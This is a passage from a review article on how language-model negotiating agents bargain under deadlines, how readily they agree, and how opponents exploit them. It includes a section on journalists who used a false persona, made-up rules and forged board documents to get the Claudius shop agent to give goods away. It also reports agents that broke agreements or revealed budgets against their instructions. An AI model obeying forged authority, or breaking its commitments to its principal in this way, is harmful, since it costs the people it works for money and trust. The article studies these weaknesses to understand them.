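| GPT-5 | 141 | 1,792 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 216 | 61 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 208 | 0 | 2.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 153 | 615 | 3.3 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 49 | 2,555 | 1.9 | 0% | 3.0% |

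Claude Sonnet 4.5's long messages are at least as likely a cause of its failure as poor negotiation, the possible cause that Sehgal and colleagues suggest. A 208-word message takes 83 seconds to speak, so fewer than three fit within a 240-second limit. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. When the prompt states the speaking rate, writing less is an obvious way to save time, but even the countdown shortened GPT-5.1-chat-latest's messages by only 6%.

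Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached many deals and hardly reacted to the countdown, but that is poor evidence of good timing. The last offers in its negotiations were worth an average of 9,108 points to the two sides combined, about what they would have received by walking away. For most other models, the average was between 18,000 and 22,000 points.

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B so slow that it rarely got past two messages. Experiments that measure delay only in rounds, such as the one in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, can't detect this slowdown.

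In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured the trade-off between thinking longer and answering in time. A model decides whether to accept or reject a simulated laboratory sample, and if it answers late, the system rejects the sample automatically. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 1. The task is not bargaining, but a negotiator who accepts too late also ends up with a refusal.

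When lateness did not matter, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost an average of 0.057 points to poor decisions if it thought first, compared with 0.268 if it did not. Most of the loss without thinking came from asking for more work on a sample it should have accepted, when too little time remained to do that work. This resembles refusing a good last offer in the hope of a better one.

A limit of 2.1 seconds removed much of the benefit of thinking. Answers that arrived in time were worth about 0.05 points more than automatic rejection, while late answers would have been worth about 0.25 points more. The model spent the most time on the decisions where thinking helped most. If bargaining agents do the same, they will miss the deadline most often when a careful answer matters most.

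How long a model takes to answer also depends on how busy its server is, which the transcript doesn't show. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a Qwen3-8B server from 8 to 56, the share of the model's answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

### Newer models with a clock

Sehgal's models are now old, and many current agents can look up the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent models on 222 tasks, such as programming and answering hard questions. The models could check a clock and were told to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%.

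A clock helps only if the model checks it. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds for a question, thought for ten minutes before it first looked at the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. When given each task's shortest time limit, it typically took 1.8 times that long.

Astra keeps time much better, but it still went more than 5% over in 34% of its runs. Most of these overruns were small, and Astra was told to work for the full period, not to finish before it ended. In a negotiation with a strict deadline, though, a small overrun is enough to lose the deal.

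Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the models how long some of their finished tasks had taken. Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the ordinary transcript, and by a factor of 5.4 without timestamps and other clues about time. Without those clues, Astra's and Fable's answers were off by a factor of about 2.6. On the longer tasks, the errors without clues were smaller, by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. Even strong models from late 2026 seem to rely mostly on written clues to judge time, so an agent bargaining under a deadline should see the time left at every turn.

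### Paying to hold out

Few researchers have tested language models in a war of attrition, where each side pays to hold out and the last one left wins a prize. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) tested two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in this game. The prize was worth 5 to each player. The first round cost 2, and each later round cost half as much as the one before. The players could talk to each other. If neither had given up by round 30, both lost what they had paid.

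The untrained model tended to end the contest early, but in a notable share of games both players gave up and nobody won, especially near the end. After Huh and Mohapatra trained the model on games of this kind, one player gave up and the other took the prize instead.

This is weak evidence about patience, because holding out soon costs very little. The fourth round, for example, costs only 0.25 for another chance at a prize of 5. The software also treated any badly formatted answer as a decision to continue, so some of the apparent decisions to hold out may have been formatting errors.

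No published experiment seems to have charged language models a fixed fee for each round of bargaining. Such a test would be useful because human subjects came close to Rubinstein's prediction in that version of the game.

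## Are they too ready to agree with the other side?

Most of the agents that Sehgal and colleagues tested failed to reach a deal when they had a time limit. Agents usually reach one when researchers limit only the number of rounds. In the core supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they agreed 98.9% of the time. A rate that high could mean that language models give in too easily, or only that a good deal was available and they found it.

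### What "too agreeable" can mean

The agreement rate is easy to measure, but by itself it is weak evidence of how well a model bargains. Two excellent bargainers would also agree nearly every time a deal could benefit both. In TERMS-Bench, models that closed nearly all the possible deals took very different shares of the surplus. Refusing often is not a sign of good bargaining either, since GPT-4o-mini closed the fewest deals and also took the smallest share.

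A high agreement rate is a bad sign if the agent accepts deals that its user would have wanted it to refuse. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes an agent that got 100 dollars off the usual price of an iPhone but still paid 900 dollars, when its user had hoped to spend 500.

*Deference* means adopting the other side's proposal instead of making a counteroffer. This can be the right choice, as when the responder in Rubinstein's game accepts the first offer. To distinguish a deferential agent from a good bargainer, an experimenter has to vary the offer. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the bicycle's seller should accept an opening offer of 248 and refuse one of 210, whereas a deferential seller would accept both.

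*Accommodation* means taking worse terms than the agent thinks it could get because the other side prefers them. Suppose a seller agent thinks the buyer would pay $260 but settles for $230 after the buyer mentions a hard month. If the agent still believes it could have gotten $260, it has given away $30 of its principal's money. If the remark convinced it that the buyer couldn't pay more, $230 may have been a reasonable price. The price is the same in both cases, so prices alone can't show whether the agent was accommodating.

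### Does training on human approval cause it?

Researchers often attribute accommodation to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to rate friendly, cooperative answers above blunt refusals, so this training makes agreeable answers more common. Researchers call accommodation *sycophancy* when it looks like a trained habit of pleasing. In an ordinary chat the model pleases its user, but in a negotiation most messages come from the opponent, so a habit of pleasing whoever is writing would work against the principal.

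A model might also accept poor offers because it overestimates the risk of ending up with no deal, rather than to please the other side. Many of the reasons that models gave Araujo and Uhlig for generous ultimatum offers concerned this risk.

The most direct test of the training explanation would compare a model before and after feedback training, in the same negotiations against the same computer program. If the training makes the model more accommodating, the later version should accept worse offers. A second test could check whether an agent concedes to please the other side or to save the deal, by telling it that the other side can't walk away. Only an agent that concedes to save the deal should then hold out for more.

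Another useful test would keep the program's prices fixed and change only its messages, using pleas that carry no information about its limit. Zhang and colleagues came close when they removed the program's messages, and two models did better without them. But those messages contained information, so the models may have misread it rather than tried to please. The differences between makers in the supply-chain experiment also count against the idea that feedback training gave every model the same bias.

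### Following the first proposal

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* measures deference in a game where agreement is useful to both sides. Two agents share a limited stock of materials such as wood, stone and gold. Each has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any material, neither scores. Each game has four rounds, and the study covers 720 games between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including games between two copies of the same model.

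In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, as in "you take six stone", usually in the first message, before either agent had described its projects. In the opening round of games that kept the same projects throughout, the other agent followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. The 20.4% is made up of 12.2% that led to the best possible joint score and 8.2% that did not.

The figures show little sign that this compliance did harm, although the study describes it as harmful. Agents reached the best joint score with 60% of the proposals they followed, compared with about 52% of all rounds in the study. The percentages would fit as few as ten followed proposals out of 49, in which case only four failed to lead to the best score. Compliance looks worse in games where the projects changed every round. Only about 41% of the followed proposals in those games led to the best score,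 perhaps because the agents could not reuse a plan that had worked before.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 44% of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. Sonnet also conceded quickly in AgoraBench, so it may have a general tendency to go along with the other side. It was still a useful partner. When the agents' goals conflicted most, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint score, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet. Coordination may be easier when one agent leads and the other follows. But a joint score doesn't show how the two divided the points, so Sonnet could have received the smaller share.

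Accepting a proposal may also just save effort. The study compares this to people accepting a good-enough suggestion to keep a conversation short and avoid friction. In a follow-up with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, when both agents could see each other's projects from the start, they repeated a disappointing plan in the next round 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain why agents settle for an early plan.

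The agents also broke many of their agreements. A language model that labeled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of rounds. In some of these, an agent proposed a division, got the other agent to agree, and then ordered whatever would earn it the most points. This is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to please, and it means that agreeable messages are a poor predictor of what an agent will do.

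### More deals than people reach

*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people more directly, using human results from a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman. The language models played suppliers and retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity under uncertain demand.

The models were more inclined to agree, which made the supply chain as a whole more efficient, but the gains were uneven. Suppliers' margins shrank when production costs rose, and they shrank more with the models, which tended to accept less profitable deals. The models were also less efficient when the supplier's costs were hidden, despite their readiness to agree.

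Kirshner and colleagues attribute the extra deals to a "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement" and suggest that feedback training may be responsible. For a party that cares only about money, this view is correct in the last round, when refusing a profitable offer leaves it with nothing. The view is shortsighted only in earlier rounds, when refusing could bring a better offer.

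People's lower rate of agreement may also be the wrong standard. The subjects in Zwick and Mak's survey often refused an offer and then asked for less money than they had turned down. A model that avoids this mistake will reach more deals than people do, even if it isn't especially eager to please.

### Taking the first offer in a market

A buyer who can compare offers from many sellers risks much less by refusing one than a buyer with a single seller, who may lose the deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents compare offers when they can. In its simulated market, built at Microsoft, assistant agents order meals for customers, and service agents answer for the restaurants. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking or live music. The assistant is instructed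 to find a restaurant that meets every requirement at the lowest price.

The customer's gain from an order is

**gain = value × fit − price**

where value is twice the average price of the dishes, and fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dishes cost 20 dollars on average, so the value is 40. An order at 22 dollars that meets every requirement gains the customer 18, and one at 17 dollars gains 23, so an assistant that takes the dearer offer loses 5 dollars. If the restaurant has no parking and the customer needs it, the order at 22 dollars is worth −22. Accepting an unsuitable offer therefore costs far more than accepting a slightly expensive one.

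Every model was severely biased towards the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this bias gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant would therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

The bias may also explain why longer lists of restaurants made the results worse. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more options contacts more unsuitable restaurants, so the first proposal to arrive is more likely to be a bad one. The extra text may also confuse the models. When the assistants saw only the three best matches for each request, so that taking an early offer did little harm, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to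 the best possible result.

Sycophancy is a weak explanation, because accepting one restaurant's proposal means turning down the others. The assistants seem to have stopped looking too soon. The formula doesn't penalize waiting, so a patient buyer would have collected several proposals before paying.

### The case for warmth

The main evidence that agreeable agents can do well comes from a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT ran in early 2025. Entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then played more than 180,000 negotiations against each other. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the entrants came from more than 40 countries. In a preliminary round, the agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract.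 All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts rather than the models.

The organizers had GPT-4.5 give each prompt two scores from 0 to 100. *Warmth* meant being friendly, sympathetic and empathetic toward the other side. *Dominance* meant being assertive or forceful and advocating for one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One organizer also scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these scores correlated well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance). The scores measure what the entrants asked for, which may differ from how the agents behaved.

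Warmer agents reached more deals in all four negotiations. The table shows roughly how much more or less an agent earned if its prompt scored 50 points higher on warmth, with dominance held constant. An agent that made no deal earned nothing in the furniture sales and 500 points in the contract negotiations.

| Negotiation | Average earnings | Change over all negotiations | Change in completed deals |
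|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | no clear change |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents earned more on average because fewer of their negotiations failed. When they reached a deal, though, they usually got slightly worse terms than colder agents.

The same pattern holds for the total value the two sides created, which they could raise in the contract negotiations by trading concessions. Negotiations with warmer agents produced more value on average, but only because they ended in a deal more often. Among completed deals, warmth had no clear relationship with total value, so warm agents weren't finding better trades.

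Dominance had no clear relationship with reaching a deal or with the average total, but it was associated with better terms in completed deals for the chair and the employment contract. A prompt that scored 50 points higher on dominance earned about $4 more for the chair. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end in deadlock. The organizers' scores suggest that coldness contributed more to this than assertiveness did.

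One entry, "The Art of the Deal", called for ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from the agent using it. Another, "Therapist 2.0", instructed its agent to build rapport above all, then use what it learned "to get every drop of value". According to MIT Sloan, that agent did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value, so a friendly tone evidently doesn't require generous terms. Some entrants also tried to manipulate the opposing model's instructions.

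Warmth and dominance together explain no more than about 1% of the variation in what agents earned. Entrants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they told the agent to prepare. A better test would add the same warm sentences to randomly chosen prompts.

The choice of model is a bigger obstacle to applying the results today. About a third of the final-round negotiations ended without a deal, which left plenty of room for warmth to help. Newer models missed few of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, so a warmer tone could not add many more.

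### When does agreeing pay?

A softer style is worthwhile when the extra deals it brings are worth more than the money it gives up in deals the agent would have closed anyway. Suppose an agent closes 65% of its possible deals and takes 60% of the surplus in each, so it collects 39% of the surplus available. If a softer style raises its deal rate to 75%, it earns more as long as its share stays above 52%. But an agent that already closes 98% of possible deals can gain at most two more in every hundred, so even if it closed them all, it would lose money if its share fell from 60% to below 58.8%.

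Differences in how often models close deals help reconcile the competition's results with the evidence on early concession. GPT-4o-mini lost many deals and could profit from agreeing more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already closed nearly all its deals in AgoraBench, so it had almost nothing to gain by being more agreeable.

Curhan told Walsh that warmth may count for less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it coldly. If the agent itself has good alternatives, as a customer does in a market with 300 restaurants, accepting the first offer is usually a mistake.

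An agent needs a point at which it will refuse, whatever its tone. The competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", set its walk-away limits before each negotiation, along with its goals and the importance of each issue. Such a limit would have prevented the iPhone purchase, but it wouldn't help an agent choose among several profitable offers.

That choice depends on the principal's patience. Suppose an agent selling the bicycle has an offer that would gain 40 dollars. If it refuses, it expects a 95% chance of gaining 45 dollars in the next round and a 5% chance of gaining nothing. Refusing is therefore worth 42.75 dollars on average before discounting. If the principal's discount factor is 0.9, that is worth 38.48 dollars today, so the agent should accept the offer. If the discount factor is 0.99, it is worth 42.32 dollars, and accepting would cost the principal about 2.30 dollars.

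## Can a tough or manipulative opponent take advantage of them?

An agent that agrees readily may do well enough when the other side bargains normally, but it is in more danger if the other side knows about this habit and plans its tactics to use it. *Exploitability* is how much an opponent gains by choosing tactics aimed at an agent's known habits.

Suppose the bicycle's seller opens at 300 dollars and answers every offer by proposing the midpoint. An offer of 220 gets a counteroffer of 260. A buyer who knows the seller's habit can offer 120 instead and get a counteroffer of 210, which is 50 dollars lower.

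Being exploited is different from losing to a better negotiator. A buyer who is good at guessing the lowest price a seller will accept will pay less to most sellers, whatever their habits. But an offer of 120 that takes advantage of a seller who splits the difference may end the talks with one who doesn't. To measure exploitability, an experimenter has to compare results against the same opponent with and without the tactic.

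In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025 buy from and sell to each other in a tournament. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller. The researchers conclude that some models systematically exploit weaker ones. But the agents had the same general prompts against every opponent, so the results are better evidence of unequal skill than of exploitation.

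### When a hard line pays

A *hardliner* demands nearly everything and never concedes. Whether this works depends on the opponent. In this invented example, two agents divide a surplus of 100 dollars. Soft and firm agents both propose an even split, but a soft agent accepts any offer, while a firm agent rejects anything below half. Each cell shows how much the agent on the left earns.

| | Against a hardliner | Against a soft agent | Against a firm agent |
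|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Soft agent | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Firm agent | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A hardliner earns $80 against a soft agent, while another soft agent would earn $50. But against another hardliner, it earns less than the $20 it would have earned by being soft, because neither gives way.

If everyone used soft agents, some users would switch to hardliners. As hardliners spread, they would meet each other more often and earn less. The switching stops when 60% of the agents are hardliners and 40% are soft. A hardliner then earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average, and a soft agent earns 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32. This mixture is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching, although everyone would earn 50 if all agents were soft.

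A hardliner gains nothing from a firm agent, but a firm agent earns little when hardliners are common. In the mixture with 60% hardliners, it earns only 0.4 × 50 = 20, because it gets no deal with hardliners. Srivastava and Aglan saw a similar loss when they replayed their games with a rule that nearly always refused offers of less than half. If all the agents are firm, each earns 50, and a lone hardliner who joins them earns nothing.

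Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, built a larger table of this kind from negotiations over items that each side values differently. They compared nine variants of language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini from 2024 and early 2025, with trained policies and simple fixed rules. An earlier study of trained game-playing programs, *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines two such rules: "tough", which never agrees to an offer and always proposes a division that is best for itself, and "soft", which always agrees.

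The method has four steps:

1. The agents negotiate with each other in pairs, and their average earnings fill in the table.
2. The researchers treat the choice of an agent as a game in its own right, the *meta-game*, in which each user picks one agent from the table.
3. They look for equilibria, which are mixtures of agents that no user would gain by leaving. The agents in the mixture survive the competition. Any other agent falls short by an amount called its *regret*, which is 12 dollars for the firm agent in the 60% mixture.
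4. Since the averages come from a limited number of negotiations, the researchers resample the data many times and repeat the calculation to see how far the results vary.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and offered the best balance between total value and fairness. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against the Tough rule. Smithline and colleagues also found that gradually adding strategic guidance to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes.

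Tough has an advantage that no party has in Rubinstein's theory. His equilibrium rules out empty threats, but Tough's threat to refuse is real because the program cannot agree. An opponent who is certain of this should accept any offer that beats no deal, however patient that opponent is. Accepting a small share from Tough can therefore be reasonable, unless the opponent gives in before Tough has shown that it won't move. Holding out until the end and getting nothing is also a mistake.

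### Begging, insults and anger

The best-known experiment on manipulative tactics is now history, since it used models from 2023. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three games:

- In the resource exchange, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and each tries to increase its total.
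- In the ultimatum game, one player has 100 dollars to share. Unlike in the classic version, both players can make offers, for up to eight rounds.
- In the sale, an object costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. Neither knows the other's figure.

Bianchi and colleagues tested tactics by having two copies of GPT-4 play each other. The first had an ordinary prompt. The second had either an ordinary prompt, instructions to fake desperation and beg, or instructions to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played 80 games of each kind. In one sale, the begging buyer wrote that it was "in such a bind" and would be forever grateful for a price of 45.

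Pretending to be desperate raised GPT-4's payoff by up to about 20%. Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, the player without the money almost never got more than half when it bargained normally. When it insulted its opponent, it came out ahead in 82% of the games with an unequal result, but so many games ended without a deal that its average payoff was about 49 dollars, roughly the same as without insults.

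Begging should not have worked on a rational opponent. Anyone can claim to be poor, so the claim is weak evidence of a buyer's limit, and the ultimatum game had no hidden limit. In Rubinstein's theory, a party that really is desperate should do worse, because it loses more by waiting. GPT-4 instead gave more to the side that seemed weaker, much as Weg's human subjects did.

An opponent could also gain by seeming confused. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 half of the 100 dollars. GPT-3.5 replied that each of them should give 50, although it had no money. GPT-4 corrected the error twice, raising its offer to 60 the first time and 70 the second. GPT-3.5 was making a mistake, but Bianchi and colleagues point out that an attacker could do the same deliberately.

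GPT-4's response to a final ultimatum depended on how familiar the game was. In the classic two-turn game, it accepted almost any amount above zero, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. When Bianchi and colleagues added an earlier turn, which did not change what the last player stood to gain by accepting, GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller. A tough opponent could have taken nearly everything in the two-turn game, but not in the longer one.

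Later work with newer models gives less support to emotional tactics. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave the buyer and the seller each one of five emotions or none, covering all 36 combinations. Each of five models from 2023 to 2025 bargained with a copy of itself over 350 products. The design comes to 378,000 negotiations. In half of these, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so the right result was no deal. In the other half, the budget was 20% above the retail price.

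The last column of the table multiplies the first two, which gives a rough average discount if failed negotiations count as zero.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Discount in completed deals | Discount over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
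| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | about 0% | about 0% |

Happy buyers did best overall, which fits the MIT competition's results for warm agents. Sad buyers got slightly larger discounts than neutral ones but closed fewer than half as many deals, so sadness didn't help overall. The comparison with NegotiationArena is loose because the sad buyers weren't told to beg.

Anger also failed for sellers. Angry sellers averaged a 17.8% markup over cost in the deals they made, compared with 12.8% for neutral sellers. But they closed about half as many deals, so their average markup over all negotiations was about a third lower.

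Sellers lowered their prices by 12.7% of the retail price per round for angry buyers, twice as much as for neutral ones. Part of that difference may arise because talks with angry buyers were shorter, and the largest concessions often come early. The angry buyers still rejected the seller's offer in 87% of their negotiations. A calculating buyer who only pretended to be angry could accept the lower price, but the results don't show how much that buyer would gain.

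Another weakness was that the prompts told angry agents to "resist aggressive discount requests", which makes sense for a seller but not for a buyer. However, prompts that only named the emotion produced similar deal rates, so the wording can't explain most of the effect.

### Getting the buyer to name its budget

Some agents are vulnerable to a simple question. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost and only the buyer was told its budget, which ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

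The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Sellers then quoted prices close to the budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Only GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models never paid more than the retail price.

Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts even when the seller didn't know the budget. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was within their budget, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. They seem to have treated the budget as a target, as Deng's agents did with their limits in early trials.

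*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weaknesses in more recent LLM buyers, which often gave in within the first few turns, revealed their limits or broke their budgets to get a deal. Qwen3-30B's first offer was usually very close to its limit, which made the limit easy to guess.

Weaker models also exceeded their budgets, much as they signed loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. In most of these cases, the budget was too small for any acceptable deal, so the agent should have walked away. The over-budget iPhone purchase that Stanford HAI describes comes from Zhu's study.

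Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much a weaker agent costs its user against a strong opponent, DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B paid about 2% more than buyers with DeepSeek-R1, so their discount from the retail price was only about half as large, roughly 3% instead of 6%.

Sellers lost more. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it gave a 17.4% discount and took in 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did as a seller. The 14% figure compares average payments, although Stanford HAI calls it a loss of profit. The loss of profit would be larger, because the goods cost the seller the same either way. If an item costs the seller $70 and would have sold for $100, a price of $86 cuts the profit from $30 to $16.

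The average payment was about 1.4 million dollars, so these percentages mostly reflect real estate deals. They measure how much money a weaker negotiator loses rather than how easily it can be exploited, since DeepSeek-R1 had no special tactics for its weaker opponents. Asking a buyer about its budget is a clearer case of exploitation, because it works only if the buyer answers.

### The shop in the newsroom

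Some opponents persuade the agent that its job has changed instead of haggling over the price. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of Anthropic's Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in its newsroom. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the shelves, described the results in an account that To Vima republished.

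The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a few people could write to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a giveaway meant to last a day. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

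Anthropic replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. For a while, the new Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then a journalist produced a forged company charter and fake board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

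The journalists won by claiming authority they didn't have, which took no skill at bargaining over prices. The second agent didn't stop them because it believed the same documents. The journalists were also persistent, and Claudius became easier to persuade as the conversation grew, even though an agent loses nothing by waiting and so should be hard to wear down. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop, suggested that Claudius had too much text to follow and lost track of its goals.

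The shop's results may overstate the risk to ordinary users. Anthropic told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use, and the journalists were trying to break it. Software outside the model's control could have enforced a minimum price whatever Claudius believed. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafes, which makes the question more practical.

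### Does reasoning before answering protect them?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, which might help them notice a trick. The most direct test would run one model against the same begging or stubborn opponent, first with its reasoning on and then with it off. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

Reasoning did not reliably keep buyers within their budgets. In Zhu's study, the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded their budgets in 1.7% to 3% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was developed from, did so in only 0.5%. As a seller, though, R1 agreed to a price below cost slightly less often than V3. The reasoning models never paid more than the retail price, but neither did V3 or GPT-4.1, so reasoning is probably not what prevented this.

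DeepSeek-R1 was also the only model in *Deal Me Maybe* built mainly for reasoning, and emotions affected it in the same general way as the others. It had the highest rate of broken budgets, at 1.8%. By the study's formula, that is a share of all negotiations, and only about 9% of those ended in a deal, so about one in five of R1's deals would have exceeded the buyer's budget.

Smithline's results don't favor reasoning models either, since o3-mini reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not, yet both were hard to exploit.

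Opening offers also matter. Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the first price and the final price with GPT-4. When Ríos and colleagues repeated the experiment, the correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. These correlations don't prove that a higher opening would have earned more, because a seller who opens high may also hold out harder. But in AgoraBench, the experimenters set the opening price themselves and found that it can affect the final price.

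Reasoning may help so little partly because agents fail to act on what they work out. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

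Failing to turn knowledge of an opponent into a better offer also limits how well one language model can exploit another. An agent that does this is less dangerous than a person or a simple program built to exploit a known weakness. This limit may be weakening as models improve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and found that more capable agents took more from weaker ones. Letting a model reason at greater length did not reliably improve its results.

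The strongest models now rarely make the most basic mistake, which is accepting a deal worth less to them than walking away. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models, including Claude Fable 5.1, negotiated contracts with four issues and could make claims that the other side had no way to check. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted such deals. But an agent that avoids them can still give most of the surplus to an opponent who begs or refuses to make concessions.

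Training an agent on the results of its negotiations may protect it more directly. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer, rewarding it for the share of the surplus it kept and penalizing it for exceeding its budget. The trained buyer made much lower opening offers and remained effective against hostile sellers.

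## How do they bargain with people?

Most of the agents described so far bargained with other software. A person may refuse a profitable offer out of annoyance, and may be less generous to a machine than to another person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested both possibilities in an experiment that stays close to Rubinstein's theory.

### Three stages and 100 points

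In March 2026, 78 people, most of them students, each played ten rounds of a bargaining game in a laboratory at the University of Osaka. In the game, which Ochs and Roth had used in 1989, two players take turns proposing how to divide 100 points, for at most three stages. The first player makes the first and third offers, and if the second player refuses the third, both get nothing. The players exchange only numbers. Both know that the first player has a discount factor of 0.6 and the second has 0.4.

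The theory's prediction comes from working backwards:

- In the third stage, the first player can keep all 100 points.
- In the second stage, those 100 points are worth 60 to the first player. The second player has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
- In the first stage, those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player. The first player therefore offers 16 and keeps 84, and the second player accepts.

A third of the subjects played each other, and the rest played GPT-5.4. For half of those who played GPT-5.4, the agent's points were worth nothing to anyone. For the other half, there was a 50% chance that a subject's pay would depend on the points a GPT-5.4 agent had won from someone else, so denying the agent points could reduce another person's pay.

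| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose points might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's openings that offered exactly half | 27 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 11 of 130 |
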